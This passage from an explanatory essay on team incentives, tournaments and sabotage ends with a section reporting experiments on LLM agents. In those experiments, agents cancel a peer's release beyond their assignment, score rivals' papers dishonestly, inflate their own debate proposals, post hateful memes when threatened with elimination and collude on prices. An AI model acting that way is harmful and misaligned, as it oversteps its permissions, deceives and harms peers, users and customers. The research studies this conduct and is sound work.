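A second weakness is that the owner can profit when the team misses its target. If one of the two workers idles, output falls by $100, but the chance of reaching the target drops from 50 percent to about 2 percent, so the owner saves about $119 in expected bonuses. The idle worker loses about $60 in expected pay and saves $50 in effort. The owner could therefore bribe one worker with $15 to do nothing, and both would gain. The other worker would lose about $60.

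Partners without an owner are supposed to throw away what they have produced if they narrowly miss the target, but by then they would all prefer to share it. A partner who expects the group to share it anyway has little reason to fear the penalty. These difficulties arise because pay is real money and has to add up to the value of output, unlike the numerical rewards that developers use to train AI agents.

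### Shirking in the laboratory

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives* (1997), Nalbantian and Schotter tested several of these schemes on 408 students at New York University. In the group schemes, students stayed in the same anonymous group of six for 25 rounds. In each round, every student chose a number from 0 to 100 to represent effort. Higher numbers cost the student more, and the computer added a random amount to the group's total. Students learned the total but never saw one another's choices.

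Under equal sharing, the efficient effort level was 75, while a selfish student would choose 12.5, a sixth of that. Average effort was about 35 in the first round and fell to 19 by the last, as the students gained experience and cooperated less.

Another scheme, based on Holmström's idea, shared all of a group's revenue among its members if output reached a target and otherwise paid each member almost nothing. In theory, it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose the efficient effort of 75, but a group that did so would still miss the target about half the time through bad luck. After the cost of effort, each member could expect only 3.5 points a round, compared with about 17 from free riding under equal sharing. Output typically collapsed once a group had missed the target repeatedly. The scheme still did worse than competition between teams when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target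 or removed the random element.

In that competition, two groups of six each shared their own revenue, and the group with the lower output also paid 360 points to the other. Average output was higher than under any of the schemes with targets. But the students could not harm the other group, so the experiment measured the benefits of competition without the sabotage it may cause.

Groups that ended the equal-sharing rounds with an average choice below 10 started the next scheme about 19 points lower than groups that had averaged between 30 and 40. Distrust learned in the earlier rounds may explain some of this gap, but each group kept the same members throughout, so some groups may have had more cooperative members from the start.

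Nalbantian and Schotter also tried checking individual effort at random. Students who faced a 70 percent chance of a check typically chose an effort level of 75, as the theory predicted. When the chance was 30 percent, most of those who had already faced the 70 percent chance made almost no effort. Only 30 students took part in these sessions, but the results suggest that occasional checks may not be enough to sustain effort.

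### Pressure from colleagues

The students could not talk to each other, identify a shirker or meet again afterward. Workers in a real team can usually do all three. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, asked how such relationships could make profit sharing work in groups where free riding should make it fail. They considered shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring. Workers feel shame only if someone notices their shirking, but they can feel guilty even when nobody is watching.

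Peer pressure is easy to add to the worked example. If shirking brings disapproval, another unit of effort earns the worker 10/n dollars and also spares them some discomfort. In a team of two, that relief must be worth $5 a unit to restore efficient effort. In a team of twelve, it must be worth about $9.17, so nearly all of the worker's incentive has to come from peer pressure rather than pay.

Shared pay gives colleagues a reason to pressure one another to work. The fruit pickers held back because fast work hurt the others, whereas under team pay slow work hurts colleagues. But each member of a team of twelve gains only 83 cents when a colleague produces another unit. Confronting a shirker is unpleasant and mostly benefits other people, so team members may free ride on monitoring too.

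Reporting a shirker to a manager may take less courage than confronting one directly. *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* describes an experiment in which workers who shared in the firm's profits gave management more accurate information about their peers. A profit share may be enough to make workers report honestly on colleagues even if it is too small to make them work harder.

In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025), people did a real task separately, so each person's contribution was identifiable and nobody could help anyone else. Surprisingly, teams produced more when they shared pay equally than when they were paid individual piece rates or competed for a prize for the best performer. The increase came from the less able participants, who may have felt guilty about benefiting from the others' work.

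This contrasts with Nalbantian and Schotter's results, but effort in their game was a number with a cash cost. People doing a real task may work fairly hard under any pay scheme, which leaves less room for free riding. Even so, participants in Freeman and colleagues' study preferred the piece rate to the other schemes.

### Working together again tomorrow

Repetition can also sustain effort. Suppose the two workers who share their output agree to work at the efficient level until one of them cuts back, after which both free ride in every round. Keeping the agreement brings each of them $50 a round. Breaking it brings $62.50 once and $37.50 a round afterward. If δ is again the present value of a dollar in the next round, the agreement can hold when

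50/(1 − δ) ≥ 62.5 + 37.5δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 50 percent. With the costs in this example, the threshold is the same for a team of any size, as long as every member notices a breach and responds to it.

Under team pay, an understanding between workers makes them work, whereas in a tournament the same kind of understanding lets them do nothing at the employer's expense. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies how an employer can design pay to use these incentives between colleagues. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover) shows that weak contractual incentives may be enough when a team repeats a task. In one of its examples, the employer can measure two managers separately, and the results of one reveal nothing about the luck of the other. It is still best to make each manager's pay depend on both results, because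 this gives the managers a reason to monitor each other and a way to punish a shirker.

As with pacts to slack off, bad luck can look like a broken agreement. Two workers who see only their joint output and apply the same midpoint rule as before would reach the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. People who work side by side have better information than joint output alone.

### Help and specialization

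We have assumed so far that a team produces only the sum of what its members could produce alone. But real teams often exist because people accomplish more together. They can specialize or help whoever is busiest, and team pay rewards them for doing so.

In the worked example, a team of two matches the $50 surplus of an individual piece rate if working together makes each unit of effort about 15 percent more productive. For a team of seven, each unit must become almost twice as productive. Whether team pay is worthwhile can therefore depend more on how much the work benefits from collaboration than on how selfish the workers are.

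### Who joins a team?

Team pay can also change who does the work. Suppose a worker who finds effort half as costly joins an ordinary worker in a team of two. The more able worker produces ten units and the ordinary worker five, and each receives $75. After the cost of effort, the more able worker nets $50, down from $100 under the piece rate, while the ordinary worker nets $62.50, up from $50. If people cared only about money, less able workers would want to join teams and more able workers would stay away.

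*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) reports the opposite at a garment plant that changed from individual to group piece rates over three years. The more productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many earned less as a result. Money therefore cannot explain their choice, and they may have valued working in a team for its own sake.

Adopting teams raised productivity by 14 percent on average. The gain was largest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined, which suggests that the first volunteers were especially good at working together. Among teams with the same average ability, those whose members differed more in ability produced more, perhaps because the weaker workers learned from the stronger ones.

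The best workers joined first, so comparing team members with everyone else would exaggerate the benefit of teams by counting speed those workers already had. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same workers before and after they join, but the earliest volunteers may still respond better to teamwork than later ones would. The plant also changed how it organized work when it changed the pay, so the 14 percent is not the effect of shared pay alone.

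### A bonus for bakery teams

*Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2015) avoided both problems with a randomized experiment in a German bakery chain. The chain's 193 shops already operated as teams, averaging seven workers each, and head office decided who worked where. Sales staff had earned fixed wages, but from April to June 2014, 97 shops could earn a monthly bonus of €100 for reaching a sales target, plus €50 for each percentage point above it, up to €300. Eligible workers split the bonus according to their hours.

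The bonus gave each worker only a very small incentive to sell more. In an average shop, another 1 percent of sales was worth about €270 a month. A team already above its target received €50 for that increase, or about €10 per eligible worker, so each worker earned less than four cents for each extra euro of sales. Some of the chain's managers had expected free riding to make the bonus useless.

Sales still rose by about 3 percent compared with the other shops. Over three months, this added about €134,000 to operating profit, against costs of €88,000, including the bonuses and the work of introducing them. The chain then offered the bonus to all its shops, and the difference between the two groups disappeared.

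Selection cannot explain this gain, because workers did not move between shops and the bonus did not change staff turnover. But the bonus was compared with a fixed wage, under which staff earned nothing extra for selling more. Even a free rider should work harder for a small share of a bonus than for no bonus. The chain did not measure individual sales, so Friebel and colleagues could not test whether individual incentives would have produced a larger gain.

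The number of customers rose almost as much as sales, while the amount each customer spent barely changed. Friebel and colleagues infer that staff worked faster and lost fewer customers to long queues. For example, one worker could handle the money while another fetched the bread, or staff on a quiet shift could prepare sandwiches for the next one. The effect was 5.5 percent in large towns, where customers had more alternatives, and zero in villages.

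About 30 percent of the staff had "mini-jobs", which were tax-free up to €450 a month. The chain excluded these workers from the bonus because the extra income could have made all their earnings taxable. In the half of the shops that relied most on them, the bonus had no effect, even though each eligible colleague could expect a larger share of it. Friebel and colleagues conclude that the staff depended on one another's effort and that peer pressure did not make the excluded workers try harder. These shops may have differed from the others in other ways, since the researchers did not assign the mini-jobs at random.

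The bonus also seemed to work better in larger shops, although more people shared it. *Incentive Strength and Teacher Productivity* reports the opposite for group bonuses in schools. When a teacher's share of the group was close to zero, raising it by ten percentage points improved student achievement by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the benefit of raising it faded as the share grew. Teachers do much of their job alone, so a bigger group mainly dilutes the reward. In a busy bakery, another motivated colleague can also make everyone else more productive.

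## Which pay schemes keep both effort and cooperation?

Team pay gives colleagues a reason to help one another, but it can leave each with little reason to work. Suppose the two workers in the worked example can also help each other. Each unit of help adds a unit to the colleague's output, and h units of help cost the helper h² dollars, the same as h units of sabotage. Ideally, each worker would contribute 10 units of effort and 5 of help, which would raise the surplus per worker from $50 to $75.

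In the earlier formula, this requires both a, the weight on a worker's own output, and b, the peer weight, to be $10. But a unit is worth only $10, so if the two workers divide exactly what they produce, a and b must add up to $10, and strengthening the reason to help weakens the reason to work. An outside owner could pay each worker $10 for every unit either one produces and charge each a fixed fee. But this owner would pay out $20 for every $10 unit and, as with Holmström's team bonus, would profit if the workers did less.

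### Smaller prizes and piece rates

Narrowing the prize spread, as Lazear proposes, can bring the peer weight closer to zero but never above it, so even a very mild tournament doesn't reward helping.

Giving a prize to everyone except the last-place contestant shifts sabotage to the weakest contestants. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that in contests with several rounds, this also gives people a reason to work hard early on instead of avoiding the lead. But contestants can still gain by harming each other.

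A piece rate and a bonus for reaching an individual standard both set the peer weight at zero. At $10 per unit, the piece rate yields its usual surplus of $50, with no sabotage and no help. Equal sharing now yields more, $56.25, because each worker receives $5 for every unit, whoever produces it, and responds with 5 units of effort and 2.5 of help. If help cost twice as much, equal sharing would yield only about $47, less than the piece rate.

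### A prize on top of team pay

An employer who can't count each person's output may still know the total and who did better. Suppose each worker receives a team bonus of k dollars per unit of joint output, and the two also compete for prizes with a spread of D dollars. With the luck in the worked example, one more unit changes the chance of winning by about eight percentage points, so

a = k + 0.08D and b = k − 0.08D.

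The peer weight is positive as long as k is greater than 0.08D, where D is the spread. If the workers share all their output equally, k is $5, so the peer weight turns negative once the spread exceeds about $63.

| Prize spread | Own weight (a) | Peer weight (b) | Effort | Help | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $5 | 5 | 2.5 | $56.25 |
| $21 | $6.70 | $3.30 | 6.7 | 1.7 | $58.33 |
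| $63 | $10 | $0 | 10 | 0 | $50 |
| $100 | $13 | −$3 | 13 | 1.5 units of sabotage | $28 |

A small prize improves on pure team pay because the extra work is worth more than the lost help. At a spread of $63, the mixture gives the same incentives as the piece rate, even though nobody measures either worker's output. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem because the ranking provides some information about who did the work.

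Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, tested a mix of team and individual bonuses on students at the University of Cologne. Each student in a group of three chose a level of effort and a level of help, which affected both colleagues equally and could be negative. The student with the highest output won the individual bonus, and each student earned a team bonus for every unit the group produced. One unit of help added two units to the group's output, so it earned the helper twice the team bonus rate, but it also lowered the helper's chance of winning by 1/60. Selfish students should therefore help only if the individual bonus is less than 120 times the team bonus rate.

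After more than an hour of practice calculations, each student faced one team bonus rate and made one decision for each of five individual bonuses. The table gives the average help for three of those bonuses, with the help predicted for selfish students in brackets. A thousand points were worth one euro.

| Individual bonus | No team bonus | 50 points per unit | 100 points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
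| 0 | −0.2 (0) | 6.0 (6) | 10.8 (12) |
| 6,000 | −5.0 (−6) | 1.5 (0) | 5.6 (6) |
| 12,000 | −9.5 (−12) | 0.0 (−6) | 0.0 (0) |

The predictions were close to the results except when the smaller team bonus accompanied the largest individual bonus. Students were predicted to sabotage one another in that case, but on average they neither harmed nor helped one another. The word "sabotage" in the instructions may have put some students off, but 63 percent of those without a team bonus, who read the same instructions, sabotaged at least once and never helped. That compares with 22 percent under the smaller team bonus and 8 percent under the larger one. Effort rose with both kinds of bonus.

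Danilov and colleagues conclude that even a small team bonus is worth adding when help matters. But the students with a team bonus also earned more, so some may have been responding to the generosity of the pay. Output per euro of wages was higher with a team bonus than without, but doubling the bonus did not raise it further. The experiment gave output no monetary value, so it can't show which pay mix produced the largest surplus.

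### Rivalry between teams

Employers can also have teams compete and let the winning team share the prize. Teammates then gain from one another's work, and the negative peer weight applies only to people on the other team. But each member still has a reason to free ride.

Majerczyk, Sheremeta and Tian (2019), in *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, tested whether adding an individual prize within the winning team would help. In each round, two teams of three students competed for a team prize and an individual prize, each worth 180 points. Students chatted with their teammates and then privately decided how many of their 60 points to contribute. In the full version, contributing more raised both the team's chance of winning and the student's own chance of getting the individual prize. Other versions awarded one or both prizes by equal division or luck.

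| Contributions affect | Prediction if students are selfish | Prediction if teams act as one | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither contest | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Contest within the team | 20 | 0 | 25.1 |
| Contest between teams | 10 | 30 | 42.6 |
| Both contests | 30 | 30 | 47.2 |

The two predictions agree in the last row because the team and individual prizes happen to balance. When everyone contributes equally, another point from one student makes the team more likely to win but makes each teammate less likely to get the individual prize, and these effects cancel out. The peer weight inside the team is therefore zero, so students who care only about themselves want to contribute as much as those who care about the team.

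Students contributed nothing on 103 occasions when only the teams competed, and on 31 when there was also an individual prize. Contributions declined over ten rounds when only the teams competed, but not when the individual prize was added. Between separate groups, the difference in average contributions could be due to chance, but students who played both versions contributed significantly more with the individual prize. Plans to hold back appeared in 60 percent of team discussions when students competed only within their team, 22 percent when only the teams competed, and 15 percent with both contests.

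These contributions had no value to anyone outside the contest, so the students who competed hardest earned the least. The students also had no way to sabotage each other. In a firm, members of one team might gain by damaging another, although each may leave the sabotage to their teammates. Competition between teams is therefore safest when the teams don't depend on each other's help.

### A promise of equal pay

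Team members can have reason to sabotage each other even without a contest if the employer decides later how much each will earn. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) models two people working on a project that either succeeds or fails. The owner can reward them only if it succeeds, and each can make the other's work easier or harder at no personal cost.

If the owner has already fixed the rewards, both workers help each other as much as they can, because a more productive colleague makes success more likely. If the owner sets the rewards afterward, the owner profits by offering more to whoever is cheaper to motivate, so each worker gains by making the other look weak. In the paper's example of a drug company, a scientist might withhold findings from a colleague to seem more valuable when the company next adjusts salaries.

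Committing to equal pay removes this gain. The owner can still decide the amount later, but has to pay both people the same. The figures below show what each person can expect after costs in one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled so that success is worth $400. In this example, sabotage raises the victim's costs by a quarter.

| Who sabotages | Owner can vary pay | Equal pay |
|---|---|---|
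| Nobody | A: $34.70, B: $34.70 | A: $34.70, B: $34.70 |
| Only A | A: $35.10, B: $31.90 | A: $33.30, B: $33.70 |
| Both | A: $32.20, B: $32.20 | A: $32.20, B: $32.20 |

When pay can vary, A gains 40 cents by sabotaging B, because A's reward for success rises from $50 to $52.80. B has the same incentive, and both end up worse off. Under equal pay, sabotaging B costs A $1.40. The owner's expected profit is about 8 percent higher if the owner commits to equal pay, or 26 percent higher if sabotage can double a person's costs.

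Equal pay can hurt an unusually productive member. In another of the paper's examples, the abler person loses about 4 percent, even though the colleague's help lowers their costs. Bose and colleagues also find that the commitment is unnecessary when the two people's work is sufficiently complementary, because weakening a colleague then makes one's own work less valuable. In the table, A's gain from sabotage is about 1 percent of A's earnings, so a slight cost or a few scruples might prevent it without any commitment.

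Equal pay also protects against people who inflate their own record, as Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*. Groups of four students added up tables of numbers and split the group's earnings either equally or in proportion to measured output. In some sessions, students could press a button that raised their measured output by as much as solving a table would, but froze their screen for 30 seconds. Pressing it is cheating rather than sabotage, but it takes some of the other members' money.

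When pay depended on measured output, 93 percent of students used the button in a given round, and they lost 14 percent of their working time. Under equal pay, 33 percent used it, and they lost 2 percent of their working time. Groups with equal pay produced 29 percent more when the button was available. Without the button, groups paid by measured output produced slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

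In a second experiment, a manager watched the recorded output and decided how to divide the workers' pay. Workers inflated their records less, and mostly by amounts too small to detect, while managers tied pay less closely to the records. The button still reduced output when managers set pay, but not under equal pay. Both experiments were short (the first lasted two ten-minute rounds), so they may understate free riding, which grew over 25 rounds in Nalbantian and Schotter's groups.

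The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank made a similar argument about groups of organisms. He reasoned that if members of a group have equal chances of reproducing, they can do better only by increasing what the group produces. According to *The evolution of competition and policing*, Frank's model predicts less competition among closer relatives, and more policing where competition is stronger. In the paper's own model, by contrast, fierce competitors can coexist with milder ones, and members who police others can coexist with members who don't. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* extends Frank's reasoning to organizations, where rewarding whole groups ties each member's success to everyone else's. But equal shares do not by themselves ensure effort, because a member that contributes nothing still receives its share. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* notes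 that such cheaters can eventually drive cooperation out of a population. Rivalry between groups may not prevent this. In the simulations in *Super-additive cooperation*, rivalry alone sustained cooperation only under narrow conditions, including limited migration between groups.

### Paying for help or keeping rivals apart

An employer who can measure each worker's output can encourage help without paying everyone equally, for example by basing most of each worker's pay on their own output and a smaller part on a colleague's. *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) treats the choice of pay scheme as a decision about how to organize work, because it can produce either a strict division of labor or a team whose members help each other.

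The main drawback of tying pay to a colleague's results is that workers bear the risk of that colleague's luck as well as their own. Still, Itoh (1991) shows in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* that some help can be worth paying for. If work becomes harder the more of it a person does, the first bit of help is almost no burden to the helper. The colleague who receives it can ease off, and so needs less pay to stay motivated.

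Shared luck is a reason to pay a worker less when a peer does well. In Itoh's model, if luck affects two jobs equally and neither worker can influence the other's results, the best peer weight is minus the worker's own weight times the correlation in luck. With an own weight of $8 and a correlation of 0.5, it is −$4. If the workers can help or harm each other, the employer has to choose between rewarding help and using relative pay to filter out shared luck. Rewarding help is always better if the two jobs are similar enough in how hard it is to motivate people to do them. Otherwise, it is better only when the correlation is below some threshold, and above that relative pay is better despite the sabotage.

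Separating the workers lowers the threshold, because the employer can then use relative pay without causing sabotage. Itoh's example is placing one candidate for promotion in California and the other in Massachusetts. But the distance also prevents them from helping each other, so separation suits jobs in which help has little value.

An employer who wants workers to help each other may need to pay for a lot of help. Ishihara (2017), in *Relational contracting and endogenous formation of teamwork*, finds that when the parties rely on informal agreements, the best arrangement involves either no help or a substantial amount. A fixed cost of helping can have a similar effect. Suppose the workers in the example must spend $4 worth of time learning about a colleague's job before they can help. At a peer weight of about $3.30, the best in the earlier table, a worker would gain less than $3 from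 helping, so they wouldn't start.

### Penalties, secrecy and outside raters

An employer that keeps a tournament can still limit sabotage by punishing it or making it harder. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, when judo's 2009 rule change let fighters commit one foul without a penalty, the number of fouls increased. They also describe a theoretical argument that giving a disqualified winner's prize to another contestant deters cheating, because contestants who might receive the prize have more to lose by breaking the rules themselves.

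Victims can punish saboteurs too, if they know who was responsible. This costs the employer nothing at first, but in one experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, retaliation could escalate when its targets were able to strike back.

Hiding the standings seems to help. In an experiment by Gürtler and co-authors on multi-round contests, people worked harder early on when rivals could not see who was ahead. But secrecy also removes feedback, which can motivate people. In a study by Charness and colleagues, participants on a fixed wage performed better when they learned how they ranked, although they made less effort if others could sabotage them.

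If workers sabotage each other through unfair ratings, the most direct remedy is to have someone else rate them. The tomato packers responded much better to large prizes when an outsider judged them. Corgnet and colleagues report that Balafoutas and co-authors found a similar difference between supervisor and peer ratings in an experiment with professional auditors. But an outside rater needs time to inspect the work, and workers may try to win the rater over.

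Colleagues are also unreliable judges of one another's output under team pay. They have a reason to overstate it, because everyone on the team gains and the employer pays for it.

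## What do AI agents do when they are ranked against each other?

Researchers can rarely control how much one person gains when another fails, but with LLM agents they can set this in one line of the instructions. They can then run the same situation hundreds of times, changing only that line, which helps separate the effect of the reward from everything else.

### Two agents and one deadline

Kanchi's experiment closely resembles the tournaments in economic theory. Two copies of the same model each prepare a software release on a shared system. Their rewards follow the formula introduced earlier, with a peer weight of −λ/2. When λ is 1, the reward depends only on the difference between the two scores.

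Each agent is assigned one release in writing, but the system lets it cancel or restart either release. Many companies work this way because permissions cover a whole role and change slowly, while assignments may change within the hour. Both releases wait for the same limited pool of machines. If an agent cancels one of its peer's jobs, the peer's score drops from 100 to 0. The instructions don't tell the agent to interfere.

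Kanchi varied whether the reward depended on the peer's score, whether the instructions listed the harmful action as an option, and whether they stated its consequences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, played 52 episodes under each of the eight combinations. The table counts the episodes in which an agent interfered with its peer's release.

| Reward depends on | Harmful action | Consequences | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
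|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Not listed | Stated or not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed | Stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Both scores | Not listed | Stated or not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both scores | Listed | Not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Both scores | Listed | Stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the instructions listed the action without its consequences, rivalry raised the number of episodes with interference from 0 to 29 out of 156. Most of the increase came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the increases for the other two models could be due to chance. Stating the consequences had a clear effect on all three models.

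The theory of tournaments doesn't predict this, because it assumes that people know what they can do and what they would gain from it. The agents had the tool for interfering in every episode and could have worked out the gain from the reward formula. Yet none of them used it unless the instructions pointed it out. (GLM-5 often returned no text in two of the conditions that did not list the action, so some of its zeros are non-answers.)

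In nine episodes, agents interfered even though their reward depended only on their own score. They gained nothing by it, like the people who paid to sabotage each other under equal wages. Under rivalry, though, the agents usually mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in their written reasoning, and often included the arithmetic.

The agents were also losing when they interfered. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, although Kanchi's simulations indicate that a perfect player could have. An agent that expects to fail has little to lose by interfering with its peer. The results are therefore weaker evidence of whether an agent with a good chance of succeeding honestly would choose sabotage.

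### Models that refused

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes, even when doing so would have benefited them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the 100 episodes are split between both models and two settings, and include some conditions in which no other model interfered either. In the second setting, agents handled security incidents. In the version where interfering was most tempting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in nine out of ten episodes, but each of the newer models played only ten. A model that doesn't interfere in ten episodes could still have a true interference rate as high as 26 percent.

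Claude Sonnet 5.5 called sabotage a "tempting shortcut" and rejected it because it would harm the other participant. About 88 percent of the two models' stated reasons for refusing concerned harm or fairness, while about 28 percent concerned whose job it was. A model that refuses because it notices a victim may overstep its assignment when it doesn't see one. Claude Opus 5.5 may also have recognized that it was being tested, which makes its refusals harder to interpret.

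In a later version of the security setting, Kanchi added software that blocked any action on the peer's incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5's peer missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 episodes without the software and in none with it. Enforcing assignments still leaves agents other ways to disadvantage a peer.

### Reviewers who compete with authors

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an alliance can undo the dispersion effect, which should otherwise make sabotage less attractive in a large group.

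In a simulated academic conference, 50 LLM agents wrote papers and reviewed those of their competitors. The conference accepted the 27 percent of papers with the highest average scores. Reviewers could score a rival's paper either honestly or two levels too low. Scoring dishonestly carried little risk, because the conference audited only 1 percent of dishonest reviews and the penalty was a two-round suspension.

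A saboteur who gets a rival's paper rejected in review frees a place for one that would otherwise have missed out. If 20 papers are equally likely to take that place and one of them is the saboteur's, the saboteur has a one in 20 chance of benefiting. If it also has four allies with one such paper each, and cares about their success as much as its own, the chance rises to five in 20, while the risk of an audit stays the same.

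Some of the conferences had two alliances of five agents, whose members could also give each other's papers the top score. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity to sabotage a rival when every agent could submit up to three papers a round.

| Reviewers | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| At conferences without alliances | 12% | 14% |
| Outside the alliances | 12% | 13% |
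| Alliance members with a joint goal | 75% | 30% |
| Alliance members who count only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

The joint goal explains only part of the difference. When Li and colleagues told alliance members to count only their own papers, 44 percent of the gap between members and other reviewers remained for DeepSeek and 71 percent for Qwen. A simple program that chose whatever maximized its own acceptances showed no such gap.

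Li and colleagues connect the remaining sabotage to earlier findings that language models favor their own group and are hostile to outsiders. But the word "alliance" may also have cued the models to play a particular role, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Under either one, the label made agents treat outsiders worse even though the agents had nothing more to gain from it.

The total value of accepted papers was about 8 percent higher at conferences where DeepSeek agents could sabotage each other than at honest conferences. This does not mean that sabotage improved the selection, because authors submitted papers more often at these conferences, and with a fixed acceptance rate, more submissions meant more accepted papers. In a separate simulation that used simple programs instead of language models, sabotage clearly weakened the relationship between a paper's scores and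 its quality.

### Debates with one winner

Some multi-agent systems have several models debate a question in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) tested what happens when the debaters become rivals. Four leading models of the time took part in ordinary debates and in debates where they were told that one participant would win and the loser would be removed from the platform. In a third version, a neutral judge commented on everyone's proposals after each round.

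| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner and a neutral judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions, share correct | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Open research questions, factuality from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The competing agents exaggerated the value of their own proposals, used more inflammatory language and criticized each other more. These changes were much larger on the open-ended tasks, which had no correct answer. On the search questions, accuracy fell only slightly. With ten debaters it was 23 percent, almost the same as in the ordinary debate among four.

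The judge made the debates calmer and more factual, but halved the debaters' accuracy on search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the debaters agreed too soon and stopped making the guesses that such questions sometimes require. When the debaters themselves voted on which proposal was worst, their votes mostly reflected the proposals' quality. But in later rounds they increasingly marked others down to save themselves, as human rivals do when they rate one another.

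These debaters could not damage a rival's work, so they mostly promoted themselves rather than sabotaging rivals. The instructions also introduced the contest and the threat of removal together, and another experiment suggests that the threat alone can have a large effect.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues had ten models choose internet memes to post on a simulated social network, where popular posts earned points. Some of the memes were hateful or presented invented claims as fact. When the instructions said an agent would be eliminated unless it reached a points target, every model chose harmful memes more often, and the average rate rose from about 43 to 58 percent. In further tests, the researchers traced the increase mainly to the elimination rule rather than to the reward or the threatening language.

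The memes harmed the people they mocked or misrepresented, not rival agents. Harmful posts did not help the agents either, because the network removed about 30 percent of them and they were worth less on average than harmless ones. The instructions included a warning about removal but not its probability.

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which the ten models could see each other's scores. The three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher by replacing their harmful choices with harmless, funny ones. The models chose harmful memes about 46 percent of the time, close to their average when they played alone without the threat of elimination. The comparison is rough because the tournament also penalized agents that posted in the same community, but it gives little reason to think that seeing the scores made the models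 choose harmful memes much more often.

Agents chose a harmful meme 63 percent of the time after the network had removed their previous post, compared with 35 percent after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not deter them. But the two models that chose the most harmful memes also lost the most posts, and such differences between models could produce this gap even if the penalty had some deterrent effect.

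### Giving up points to stay ahead

An agent that posts a hateful meme may simply be wrong about what will earn points. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues showed models exactly what each choice would pay. Eight models chose how to allocate points between themselves and a peer. One version offered these options:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer |
|---|---|---|
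| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

Choosing A maximizes a model's own score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which gave them one point less than A and their peer six points less. They justified such choices in ethical terms, for example by pointing out that both sides gained something. Llama 4 Maverick was more destructive and accepted losses to impose heavy penalties on its opponent, while Grok 3 Mini prioritized its own score.

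It is hard to say what these choices reveal about a model's preferences. The study describes Mistral Small as consistently cooperative, but in another version of the game Mistral Small reliably chose the same option as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The instructions also described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, which may have suggested that relative standing mattered. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models psychological questionnaires about envy, but acknowledge that a model may report emotions it does not have. All eight models are now old, and several were small even at the time of the study.

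Other agents have held back for mutual benefit. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents bid for network capacity, which was divided in proportion to their bids. In Brookins and Jindapon's experiment, people in a similar contest did not collude on average.

Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, split the capacity equally and net 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the capacity but nets 0.9.

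Agents told to maximize their immediate profit moved to the equilibrium. Agents came close to the best joint outcome when their instructions explained the advantage of lower bids, suggested a way to signal cooperation and told them to punish a partner who exploited their cooperation. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but it doesn't show that they would have come up with one themselves.

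Cooperation also faded as the game neared its end. In another game, where each agent chose a quantity, the equilibrium was 5 units each, and the best joint outcome came at 3.75 each. One agent kept to 3.75 for several rounds, then chose 4.5 in the second-to-last round and 5.25 in the last. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's study, groups of people also lost the benefits of communication in the final round.

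The two bidders' restraint looks less admirable to the network operator, whose revenue falls from 1 to 0.2.

### Sellers who keep prices high

Collusion does not require a ranking. Competing businesses each earn their own profits, but all of them can earn more, at their customers' expense, if none undercuts the others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had copies of DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without knowing how demand would respond. They instructed the agents to maximize long-term profit but did not tell them to cooperate.

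| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

This broadly agrees with the theory that large groups find it harder to collude, although three sellers raised prices more than two sellers did. The increase may have been larger because competition usually lowers the benchmark price as the number of sellers grows, which leaves more room to raise prices above it. The three sellers also took longer to settle on a price.

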